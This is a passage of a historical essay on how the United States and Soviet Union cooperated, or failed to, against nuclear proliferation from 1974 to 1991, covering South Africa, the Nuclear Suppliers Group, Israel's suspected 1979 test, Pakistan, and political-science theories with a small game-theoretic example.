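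The Nuclear Museum attributes the test's cancellation to Western pressure and says that South Africa ordered its engineers to dismantle the site. But the weapons programme continued. The Valindaba plant kept producing highly enriched uranium, and during the 1980s South Africa built six nuclear weapons and began a seventh.

The first two assurances were therefore false. South Africa did intend to develop nuclear explosives, and the shafts in the Kalahari were for testing them. The third seems to have held, unless a flash that an American satellite recorded over the southern oceans in September 1979 came from a South African test. Washington remained uneasy enough to seek a new promise from Vorster's successor. Another State Department cable, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in South Africa*, told the ambassador to give the new prime minister a paper stating the American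 understanding that South Africa would neither develop nor test nuclear explosives, and to ask him to confirm it.

Preventing a test hindered South Africa's programme less than it would have hindered most others. A gun-type bomb is so simple that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested the design. South Africa could build a usable arsenal without a nuclear test, and its main bottleneck was enriched uranium, which the 1977 diplomacy did not address. Safeguards at the Valindaba enrichment plant would have mattered far more than preventing a test. Britain and the United States kept asking for them, but with a deadline in Lagos approaching, diplomats had secured promises about the test site and put off the question of the plant.

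Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, credits American intelligence with correctly judging in 1977 that the West could delay the South African bomb but not prevent it. The analysts were right that the programme would survive but too pessimistic about testing, since they also wrote that no credible Western threat would deter South Africa once it had decided to test. The delay is hard to measure because South Africa had no uranium core to explode in August 1977. The pressure prevented an open test, which would have made South Africa a declared nuclear power only three years after India's explosion and given its neighbours a reason to seek protection or weapons of their own.

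South Africa gave up its weapons for reasons that had little to do with the events of 1977. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the programme closed as the Cold War ended, Namibia became independent and Cuban troops left Angola. Technicians took the six bombs apart before South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the arsenal only in 1993, and the IAEA then visited the former weapons sites, including Vastrap, to check his account. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) draws on the records of those visits.

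## Export rules, regular consultations and tolerated programmes, 1974–1991

India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In response, a group of supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to work on rules for nuclear exports. American and Soviet diplomats had worked together in this group for two years by the time Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the Kalahari in 1977.

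### India's test and the London meetings

The plutonium for India's device came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

The treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment, but it did nothing to discourage sales of enrichment or reprocessing plants and did not mention technology such as designs and know-how. A committee of treaty members under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, was drawing up a list of exports that required safeguards. A British file, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), shows that American and Soviet experts compared their own versions of this list in early 1973, a year before India's test. But France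 had not signed the treaty and did not join the committee, so other exporters feared that France would undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards.

Kissinger was a reluctant founder of the suppliers' group. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) quotes him telling his staff in August 1974 that he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He thought that any new nuclear power would threaten many other countries before it threatened the United States, and that those countries should therefore share the work. He decided to approach Moscow and Paris first.

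The Soviet Union agreed to attend within about two months of being approached by the United States in October, although it would be the only communist government taking part. France did not agree until April 1975 because it feared that countries without nuclear industries would accuse it of joining a cartel. West Germany would not attend without France. To win France over, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

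The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. They finished a set of guidelines that November, and the group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### How the trigger list works

The guidelines include a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, among them fissile material, reactors, heavy water, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Members may export these goods, but putting an item on the list triggers conditions for its sale. Before a government approves the export of a reactor, for example, the buyer's government must:

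- promise not to use it to make any nuclear explosive device;
- accept IAEA safeguards on it;
- protect it against theft and sabotage;
- impose the same conditions if it passes the item on to another country.

The first condition covered explosions for peaceful purposes as well as weapons, which closed the loophole India had used. Exporters also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to consult one another about sales to unstable regions. Each government applied the guidelines, which were not a treaty, through its own export licensing.

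The list did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, which control the power supply to the motors of enrichment centrifuges. Factories use inverters for many other purposes, and the guidelines placed no conditions on selling them.

The guidelines left a larger gap for plants that a country built for itself. Canada wanted exporters to insist on "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear plants to the IAEA, but the guidelines required safeguards only on exported items and certain plants copied from them. A country outside the NPT could therefore import a reactor under inspection and make weapons material in a separate, uninspected plant.

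### Allies who sold and a rival who agreed

The Soviet Union regularly sided with the stricter exporters at the London meetings. Bidgood and Potter write in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* that Washington therefore agreed more often with Moscow than with France, West Germany or Japan. The Soviets had learned from China's example, and the Americans from India's, how a country could turn foreign help into a bomb.

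The two governments disagreed on some points. In 1976 Soviet delegates told British officials that they doubted some American proposals were practical (*Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*, 2023). In another conversation that year, a Soviet delegate named Morokhov said that recent American actions had discouraged him, and mentioned a protest over a paper on safeguards (*Pages 26-32 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*, 2023).

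France was the main obstacle to stricter rules. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written by two members of Kissinger's White House staff after the first meeting, reported that France would not make sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants depend on full-scope safeguards. West Germany generally supported France, and the others would not accept stricter conditions than France did. French diplomats said that full-scope safeguards would in effect impose the NPT on countries that had refused to sign it, as France itself had.

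Before the September meeting, the same two officials, Elliott and Lodal, sent Kissinger a second memorandum advising against a confrontation. They thought the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany, but had too little leverage to change their policies and might break up the talks by trying. Soviet support did not help, because any member could block a decision and the countries with plants to sell were American allies.

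France also wanted favours in return for cooperating, including looser US and allied controls on strategic exports to communist countries, because French companies hoped to sell the Soviet Union six to twelve power reactors. Western governments were thus restricting their own sales to the Soviet Union while working with it to limit nuclear exports to third countries.

The guidelines did not block three disputed sales. West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. When Kissinger objected to the Pakistani sale in March 1976, the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied that it was consistent with the principles agreed in London, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. He was probably right, since France had made sure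 the rules would allow the sale.

Seven more countries joined the group in 1976, including three Soviet allies. Carter's diplomats then pressed for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany still refused. The group stopped meeting in 1978, after the IAEA published the group's guidelines. In 1981 Moscow suggested reviving the group to expand the guidelines. The United States and the other main Western suppliers declined because they expected developing countries to complain of discrimination. Washington instead asked individual governments to block particular dual-use exports, especially to Pakistan.

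### Consultations through the collapse of détente

American and Soviet officials also discussed nonproliferation without the other suppliers. Potter (2009) says that they met every six months at ambassadorial level from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Press reports from the time give a later start date. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note* describes a four-day meeting in Helsinki in April 1985 as the fifth since the two powers agreed in 1982 to consult regularly. The accounts probably differ because they count different kinds of meetings. American and Soviet officials had often met around IAEA sessions, and in December 1982 they began a numbered series of separate meetings, held about every seven months up to the Helsinki round.

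For the December 1982 meeting in Washington, the State Department proposed two or three days of talks, according to a cable in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file on the Soviet Union. There would be full sessions at the beginning and end and two working groups in between. One group would discuss safeguards, the storage of plutonium under international control, and how to assure countries of fuel supplies. The other would discuss the trigger list and dual-use exports. The agenda also included each side's general policy, an international agreement on protecting nuclear material, and the American reassessment of the IAEA. The United States had suspended its participation in the agency that September after a majority of members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials.

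By then détente, the easing of superpower tensions in the early 1970s, was over. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in late 1983 it walked out of talks on limiting nuclear missiles in Europe. Before a fourth round of nonproliferation talks, due in Moscow in November 1984, an American official said the two powers had planned no other high-level contacts on arms control, according to a report on Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The next round, in Helsinki, was meant to align the two countries' positions, where possible, before the 1985 NPT review conference. At their Geneva summit, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, endorsed the consultations in a joint statement of 21 November 1985, calling them "businesslike and constructive" (Reagan Library, 1985).

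The talks survived mainly because both governments still wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In a December 1981 cable, the State Department described the Soviet Union as mostly a strong supporter of export restraint and of better IAEA inspections, and noted that it had rejected demands from developing countries for free access to nuclear technology. The consultations were also easy to sustain because neither side had to give up a weapon or make a public concession, and experts could work on export lists while their leaders were barely speaking.

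Potter had warned in 1985 that this might not last. He thought that if the United States and other Western suppliers relaxed their rules, Soviet leaders might decide they were losing sales and influence for no benefit by keeping strict controls. American officials found Moscow much less helpful over particular countries than over general rules. They complained in the December 1981 cable that the Soviet Union was Libya's main nuclear supplier, would not pressure India, and could do more to persuade Cuba to join the treaty for a nuclear-free Latin America.

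### Each power and its own clients

When the superpowers cooperated over particular countries, each usually restrained the states that depended on it. The United States was much better placed than the Soviet Union to threaten South Korea or Taiwan, neither of which had diplomatic relations with Moscow.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions protecting the country. Park planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have given him plutonium. In 1975 American officials threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT that April. France had refused to change the rules for everyone, but Washington stopped this sale by persuading South Korea to cancel it in January 1976.

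Taiwan belonged to the NPT but was secretly working on reprocessing. It had a large Canadian research reactor, similar to the one that produced India's plutonium. Under American pressure, its government promised in September 1976 to stop the reprocessing work, but did not fully keep the promise. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

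Both governments gave in because they relied on the United States for defence and nuclear fuel. Even so, stopping Taiwan's programme took more than a decade and required a spy inside it. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares the South Korean case with American efforts over Iran, Pakistan and the West German sale to Brazil, and concludes that optimism about such persuasion is misplaced.

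Moscow had a similar opportunity in North Korea, where it had built a small research reactor in the 1960s. In the early 1980s American satellites observed a larger one under construction at Yongbyon, and American officials urged the Soviet Union to bring North Korea into the NPT. Moscow offered to build nuclear power stations for North Korea if it joined the treaty, which it did on 12 December 1985, three weeks after the Geneva summit.

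The Soviet Union had persuaded North Korea to sign the treaty, but North Korea delayed the safeguards agreement that the treaty required, and inspectors did not get access to its main nuclear plants until 1992. The Yongbyon reactor, which could produce plutonium for weapons, began operating in 1986. The Soviet Union never built the power stations, and it lost most of its influence over North Korea as the Soviet economy failed.

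Moscow was more lenient with India, its most important partner in Asia outside the communist world. In 1988 it leased India a nuclear-powered submarine and agreed to build two power reactors there without requiring full-scope safeguards. The London guidelines allowed this because France and West Germany had kept that requirement out of them.

### Israel and the flash of September 1979

Israel had been working towards a bomb since the late 1950s, with a reactor and other help from France. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a secret understanding that Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached in 1969. The United States would accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it ambiguous and drew no attention to it. By 1974 American intelligence believed that Israel had a small stockpile of weapons.

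Leslie Gelb of the State Department explained in March 1978 why the United States had done so little about Israel's nuclear programme. Israel's heavy dependence on American aid gave the United States a great deal of leverage in theory, but Israel had strong support in American politics, its programme was secret, and Carter cared more about a Middle East peace settlement. After the Kalahari episode, Carter's government had asked Israel for a full account of its nuclear dealings with South Africa. Israel denied any cooperation on weapons and did not answer the rest of the question. In September 1977 Carter decided not to press further for the time being. Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator on nonproliferation, warned that critics could later accuse the United States of complicity.

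Two years later Carter faced the possibility of an Israeli nuclear test. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern oceans. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short flash and then a longer one, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. If this was a bomb, its yield was only about 1.5 to 2 kilotons. Carter wrote in his diary that day that it might have been South Africa, Israel "using a ship at sea, or nothing".

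There were reasons for doubt. The satellite was ten years old and past its design lifetime, and its two light sensors gave different readings for the brightness of the second flash. Aircraft that sampled the air found no radioactive debris. New Zealand scientists thought they had detected fallout in rainwater, but their samples turned out to be contaminated.

Two panels of scientists reached different conclusions. In October three experts convened by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, said he would bet two to one that it was a nuclear explosion, but suggested that a larger group look for other explanations. The White House then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. They concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have been sunlight reflecting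 off a small meteoroid or a piece of debris near the satellite. Garwin served on this panel too and accepted its conclusion. Burr and Cohen could not establish why he changed his mind.

Many intelligence officials disagreed with the Ruina panel. In June 1980 Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called its report a "white wash, due to political considerations". His main evidence was underwater sounds that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory in the far south of the Indian Ocean. That December White House staff learned that sheep slaughtered near Melbourne in October 1979 had unusually high levels of iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear explosions, but investigators still had to rule out industrial or medical sources.

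A finding that someone had tested a bomb would have put Carter in a very difficult position. If South Africa had tested it, African governments would have demanded sanctions just as Britain was hosting talks in London to end the war in Rhodesia. If Israel had tested it, Carter might have had to punish a country whose peace treaty with Egypt he had helped negotiate six months earlier. Israel would also have broken the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which it had joined in 1964. The panel's doubts made it easier for Washington to resume nuclear talks with South Africa in January 1980.

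That does not prove politics influenced the scientists. Vela satellites did produce false signals, and the panel did not have the full analysis of the underwater sounds. But Carter was not convinced by the panel's first conclusions. In February 1980, a few weeks after receiving them, he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Burr and Cohen also think a test is the better explanation, and the later evidence supports them. They acknowledge that the question remains open, because several important American reports were still classified when they wrote.

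The United States did not brief the Soviet Union on the flash until 30 October 1979, after newspapers had reported it. Britain, France and West Germany had known for a month. In 1977, by contrast, Brezhnev had told Carter about the Kalahari site before the Soviet press reported it. The delay in 1979 surprised Thomas Watson, the American ambassador in Moscow. Secretary of State Vance explained that the first information had been inconclusive and that allies had worried about other negotiations, such as those on Rhodesia. Ivan Morozov, a Soviet nuclear official, thought South Africa was probably responsible and called for "very energetic measures". When Smith asked him a month later what the Soviet Union knew, Morozov said only that his own office had no information.

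### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India. American pressure helped persuade France to abandon the reprocessing plant in 1978, but by then Khan was building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta. In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan, as American law required when a country imported enrichment equipment without full safeguards.

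The United States reversed this policy within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. It wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and the weapons had to pass through Pakistan, whose intelligence service distributed them. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, could therefore stop the operation if Washington pressed him too hard about Kahuta. Brzezinski advised Carter on 26 December that nonproliferation could no longer determine American security policy towards Pakistan. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts".

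Reagan offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighter aircraft, and Congress suspended the aid ban. In December 1981 the State Department instructed the ambassador in Moscow to say, if the Soviets brought up Pakistan, that the United States was still seeking safeguards there and was not supplying nuclear items. This was true, but it left out the aid that gave Zia less reason to give in. Moscow had good reason to fear a bomb in a country that was helping to kill Soviet soldiers, but it had little influence over Pakistan, and the war in Afghanistan gave Washington a strong reason to protect Zia.

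Reagan still set limits on nuclear testing. Rabinowitz, in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. "Pik" Botha*, finds that his administration made bargains over tests with Pakistan and South Africa, and that Nixon's understanding with Meir influenced both bargains. Botha said he had promised Reagan in May 1981 that South Africa would not test without first telling Washington, and that in return the United States stopped obstructing French fuel for a South African power station. The South African record confirms that they discussed tests and fuel, but the American secretary of state's summary mentions no promise. Such bargains spared Washington the embarrassment of an open test but let the weapons programmes continue, as Carter's bargain with South Africa had in 1977.

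In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so every year until October 1990, when Bush refused and most aid stopped. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, completed in February 1989, had removed the main reason for giving Pakistan the benefit of the doubt. It may not fully explain Bush's refusal, because American intelligence also had stronger evidence of a Pakistani bomb by 1990.

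The Gulf War of 1991 also led to tighter export rules. Inspectors in Iraq, which belonged to the NPT, uncovered a large secret weapons programme that relied heavily on imported dual-use equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting again that year. In 1992 it adopted controls on dual-use exports and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, with the agreement of France and Germany. The Soviet Union, which had asked for the meetings to resume eleven years earlier, had dissolved by then.

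## Why the superpowers cooperated in some cases and not in others

Over thirty years the United States and the Soviet Union wrote a treaty together, agreed on export rules and shared warnings about test sites. But each rejected the other's approaches about China's programme, and the United States put no serious pressure on Israel or Pakistan when it needed their help. The reasons both superpowers wanted few nuclear states are fairly clear, but it is harder to explain why they acted together against only some programmes.

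### Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered the most direct explanation in a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They called the cooperation collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of other states.

Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two older views of the NPT, one that it was a grand bargain most states accepted willingly, and the other that it was a cartel the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. They built a game-theoretic model, which works out each government's best choice given what the others are likely to do, and concluded that each view is incomplete without the other. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they will renounce the bomb if they expect others to do the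 same. A few states want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them because their neighbours would otherwise lose their reason to hold back. Coercion takes considerable resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without being forced.

One country's restraint could depend on another's, as in Sweden's case. In 1963, the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons rather quickly (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*). He said Sweden had no desire to do so, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement between the great powers would spare his government the choice.

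The superpowers had reason to act together because they could share the burden of enforcement and each could make sure that the other did not exploit its efforts. If Washington alone had pressed a country to stop, Moscow could have offered that country protection and gained a client state.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after seeing how nuclear-armed allies behaved. France obstructed American leadership of NATO, and China challenged Soviet leadership of the communist world.

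This account fits the Soviet Union well. Moscow promised China a model bomb in 1957, broke with Beijing soon afterwards, and by 1975 was one of the stricter nuclear exporters. The history of the treaty also supports the account. The idea had been around since Ireland's first drafts, but Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer to judge for themselves how risky the spread of nuclear weapons would be. Their assessment of that risk therefore changed in the 1960s, although this does not prove that France and China changed it.

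Coe and Vaynman then tested their predictions against data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join the NPT or did not comply with it. They found that the reactions supported the theory, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. They also documented collusion between the superpowers in the negotiations and in later crises. Both responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed reluctant states to join, and refrained from helping or reassuring states that wanted a bomb.

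Data of this kind cannot test the theory for the years before 1968, when there was no treaty to join or break. That excludes Harriman's approach to Khrushchev and the dispute over the Multilateral Force (MLF). Similar reactions are also weak evidence of an understanding between two governments, because each may have its own reasons. Letters between Brezhnev and Carter show that they were in contact about South Africa in 1977. Without those letters, it would be hard to tell from American pressure and Soviet denunciations whether the two governments had communicated.

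### Germany and the end of American invulnerability

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the main reason the superpowers turned to nonproliferation. In a review for Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues' *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the Soviet Union had worried about Germany all along, and that nonproliferation was part of the superpowers' wider effort to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other.

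He starts with American policy in the 1950s. Washington tried to keep Euratom from building its own plant for separating nuclear material, but after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, Eisenhower's government felt it had to share some nuclear weapons with its allies. Members of Congress who inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that American control over some of the warheads had become dangerously weak. The United States could tolerate this weak control while Soviet forces could hardly reach American territory. Once they could, a war that began with an ally's weapon might end with American cities destroyed. The Berlin and Cuban crises showed the danger, and Washington began to centralise control.

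The French general Pierre Gallois had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thought the United States should encourage its European allies to build nuclear weapons, so that Moscow would remain under pressure even if Washington hesitated to fight. American leaders considered this far too risky.

Soviet evidence supports Nuti's emphasis on Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations saying that "the treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would bring the danger of a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India for exploding a nuclear device in 1974. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and Soviet leaders thought a nuclear India might help balance China.

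Mutual vulnerability explains the shift of the early 1960s better than it explains later cases. The strategic balance barely changed between August 1977, when Carter and Brezhnev exchanged messages about the Kalahari, and early 1980, when Carter offered aid to Pakistan despite its enrichment plant, so factors more specific to each country must explain the difference.

### An American policy older than the treaty

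The historian Francis Gavin thinks American policy was more continuous than Nuti does. He argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of independent nuclear forces among friends and enemies alike, through treaties, coercion and promises of protection. He calls these efforts "strategies of inhibition" and considers them as important as containing the Soviet Union or promoting open markets. As early as 1956, Eisenhower's adviser Harold Stassen said the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) credits the strategies of inhibition with helping to keep proliferation slow for more than seven decades.

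If, as Gavin argues, Washington wanted to stop new nuclear forces for its own security, it had reason to work with anyone who could help, even an enemy. In the forum on the origins of the NPT, Gavin and colleagues likewise attribute the superpowers' collusion to shared national interest rather than any noble aim.

But a constant aim cannot explain why the results varied so much. In her review of Gavin's article, Elisabeth Roehrlich warns that governments and scholars have tended to exaggerate the consistency of American policy when it was politically convenient. Lyndon Johnson's officials, for example, claimed that every administration since the Second World War had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and left out Atoms for Peace. Julia Macdonald points out that if civilian nuclear aid, American warheads in allied countries and the Multilateral Force all count as inhibition, it is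 hard to say what would not. Since Gavin writes about American strategy, his argument also does little to explain when Moscow would agree to help.

### Threats, bribes and a market in reactors

Daniel Verdier, a political scientist, asks how the superpowers could get other states to comply as cheaply as possible. He models proliferation as many small arms races, each between two local rivals. In each pair, *z* measures how intense the rivalry is and *c* is the cost of building nuclear weapons. If both states refrain, each gets 0. If both arm, each gets −*c*. If only one arms, it gets *z* − *c* and its rival gets −*z*. The superpowers offer each state a payment *a* for giving up the bomb and threaten a sanction *d* if it refuses. A state will accept and comply only if

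*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

The condition is the same whether or not the rival accepts. A state needs a larger inducement to comply when the rivalry is fiercer, and a smaller one when weapons are expensive or sanctions are heavy. Verdier adds a separate punishment for states that accept and then cheat, since inspectors may not catch them.

A treaty that offers everyone the same terms is easy to negotiate, but terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they need to join. Verdier therefore expects three kinds of treatment. States with little reason to want a bomb, such as Mexico or Senegal, join for what the treaty itself offers. States with a stronger reason also need an individual threat or security guarantee, as South Korea and Taiwan did. The superpowers leave out states that would demand too much to join, and sometimes punish them.

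The model describes the first two groups well, but Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and received large amounts of American aid. Verdier also treats the nuclear powers as a single player and deliberately leaves out their dealings with one another. His model can therefore show which tools would suit which country once the superpowers are cooperating, but not why they cooperate.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that states usually acquire the nuclear technology they need through trade. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get better technology with fewer conditions. The great powers act as "thwarters", trying to restrict sales and attach safeguards to them. Gheorghe expects them to do this best when there is only one great power and worst when there are several, and to be less effective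 when they are bitter rivals.

This helps explain why the superpowers could not simply impose full-scope safeguards at the London meetings when France and West Germany wanted to sell plants.

Gheorghe supports her theory with a count of new nuclear states. Seven appeared between 1945 and 1974, when she considers the superpowers too hostile to cooperate much, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, one country acquired the bomb and one gave it up. But the seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which would hardly have cooperated to stop their own programmes. Without them, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight in the second, which is a small difference.

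The general level of hostility between two powers seems to matter less than whether the third country is useful to one of them against the other. American and Soviet officials began their numbered series of nonproliferation meetings in 1982, when relations were very poor. Rivalry did much more damage to cooperation over Pakistan, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union.

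Several of these writers expect nonproliferation to become harder for the great powers. Gheorghe predicts more proliferation as the number of great powers grows, and Anderson and colleagues argue that American policy is already becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing competition is eroding the nonproliferation system, but that cooperation would still be in the interests of the United States, China and Russia. Coe and Vaynman designed their theory for two superpowers. Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union did.

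### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how an alliance or a rivalry can change the outcome. Two powers, A and B, each decide whether to press a third country to abandon its weapons programme. Assume for now that the pressure works only if both press. If they do, each gets the benefit of stopping the programme, minus what it loses by pressing. If only one presses, it takes that loss and the programme continues, while the other protects the target and gains a grateful client. If neither presses, both get 0.

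A gains 10 if the programme is stopped, loses 3 by pressing, and would gain 4 by protecting the target. The table shows what B gets when A presses, for different values of B's own gains and losses.

| Situation | B's benefit | B's cost | B's gain from protecting | If B presses too | If B protects | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither power needs the target | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | Presses |
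| The target is useful against A | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | Defects |
| The target is B's ally | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Defects |
| B sees little danger | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 | Defects |

In the top row, both powers do best by pressing together, but neither wants to press alone. If A presses, it gets 7 when B joins in and loses 3 when B does not. If A holds back, it gets 4 when B presses and 0 otherwise. So A should press only if it thinks B is more likely than not to join. A private message can therefore matter even when both governments want the same result, because it makes each more confident that the other will press.

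In the other rows, B defects, and A will not press either if it expects this. The programme then continues, even in the second and third rows, where both powers would like it to end.

The answer for an ally of B changes if B has enough influence to stop the programme alone. If A stays out, B gets 10 − 8 = 2 by pressing its ally and 0 by leaving the programme alone, so it presses. A then gets its full benefit of 10 without doing anything. But if A presses as well, B can get 4 by defending its ally, which is better than 2, so A's pressure would make things worse. This resembles the South Korean case, in which Washington stopped the sale of a reprocessing plant by threatening its own ally, and Moscow had no useful part to play.

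### Six cases compared

Real governments do not know these numbers and can change them by offering concessions. The table below lists what governments seem to have weighed in six cases.

| Case | Target's alignment | Harm each power expected | Leverage | Action asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963 | Formally a Soviet ally, but in open dispute with Moscow | Washington: very serious. Moscow: opposed to the bomb, but denied that it was a danger | Moscow had already withdrawn its aid; Washington had little except force | Washington asked for Soviet action, or acceptance of American action | Khrushchev declined; China tested in 1964 |
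| West Germany, 1962–1968 | American ally | Moscow: extreme. Washington: serious, but it also feared losing West German support | Washington protected West Germany; Moscow could refuse to sign a treaty | Moscow asked for a ban on any West German share in nuclear weapons | Both powers agreed on the NPT; the MLF was never built |
| China, 1969 | Hostile to both, but a possible partner for Washington | Moscow: serious. Washington: feared a Soviet victory more than Chinese weapons | Moscow had forces on the border; neither had much peaceful influence | A Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike | Washington gave no consent; Moscow did not attack |
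| South Africa, 1977 | No alliance with either, but close economic ties to the West | Both: another nuclear state, and anger in Africa | The United States and France could withhold fuel and reactors; Moscow could only publicise the site | Moscow asked Western governments to stop the programme | No test that year; South Africa later built six bombs |
| Pakistan, 1979–1990 | American partner in the Afghan war | Moscow: a hostile neighbour with a bomb. Washington: serious, but less urgent than the war | Washington supplied aid and aircraft; Moscow had little | No joint measure; Washington sought safeguards and restraint on testing | The programme continued |
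| Israel, 1969–1979 | American partner | Moscow: a threat to its Arab partners. Washington: damage to the NPT and to peace talks | Washington had a great deal in theory; Moscow had little | No joint measure; Washington asked Israel to keep its weapons ambiguous | Washington tolerated an undeclared arsenal |

The superpowers cooperated most clearly over West Germany and South Africa. In both cases Moscow asked Washington to restrain a country that Washington could influence, and Washington already wanted much the same thing. The request went the other way in the 1980s, when American officials asked Moscow to bring North Korea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither superpower had much influence left over China except force, so asking the other for help meant asking it to accept a war.

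West Germany is the hardest of these cases to explain, because one would usually expect a power to protect its ally. Three things made it easier for Washington to refuse West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Most of the other allies had turned against the MLF, the treaty applied to every non-nuclear state and so did not single out West Germany, and the Nuclear Planning Group gave the West Germans a voice in strategy in place of the MLF's ships. Washington also went on protecting West Germany with its own nuclear weapons. This arrangement was very close to Verdier's combination of a general treaty and an individual guarantee.

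Pakistan provides the best test of what makes cooperation fail, because Washington treated the same programme differently as circumstances changed. It cut off most aid in 1979 but offered it again within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Washington stopped aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Intelligence on the bomb had also improved by then, which may help explain the 1990 cutoff but not why aid had resumed.

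The political scientist Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz argue that Washington was still pursuing nonproliferation when it bargained with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan over nuclear testing, because an open test might have led other countries to follow. This is a fair point, but Macdonald suspects the United States would have gone further if it had needed these countries less, for example by making the sale of F-4 aircraft to Israel depend on Israel signing the NPT.

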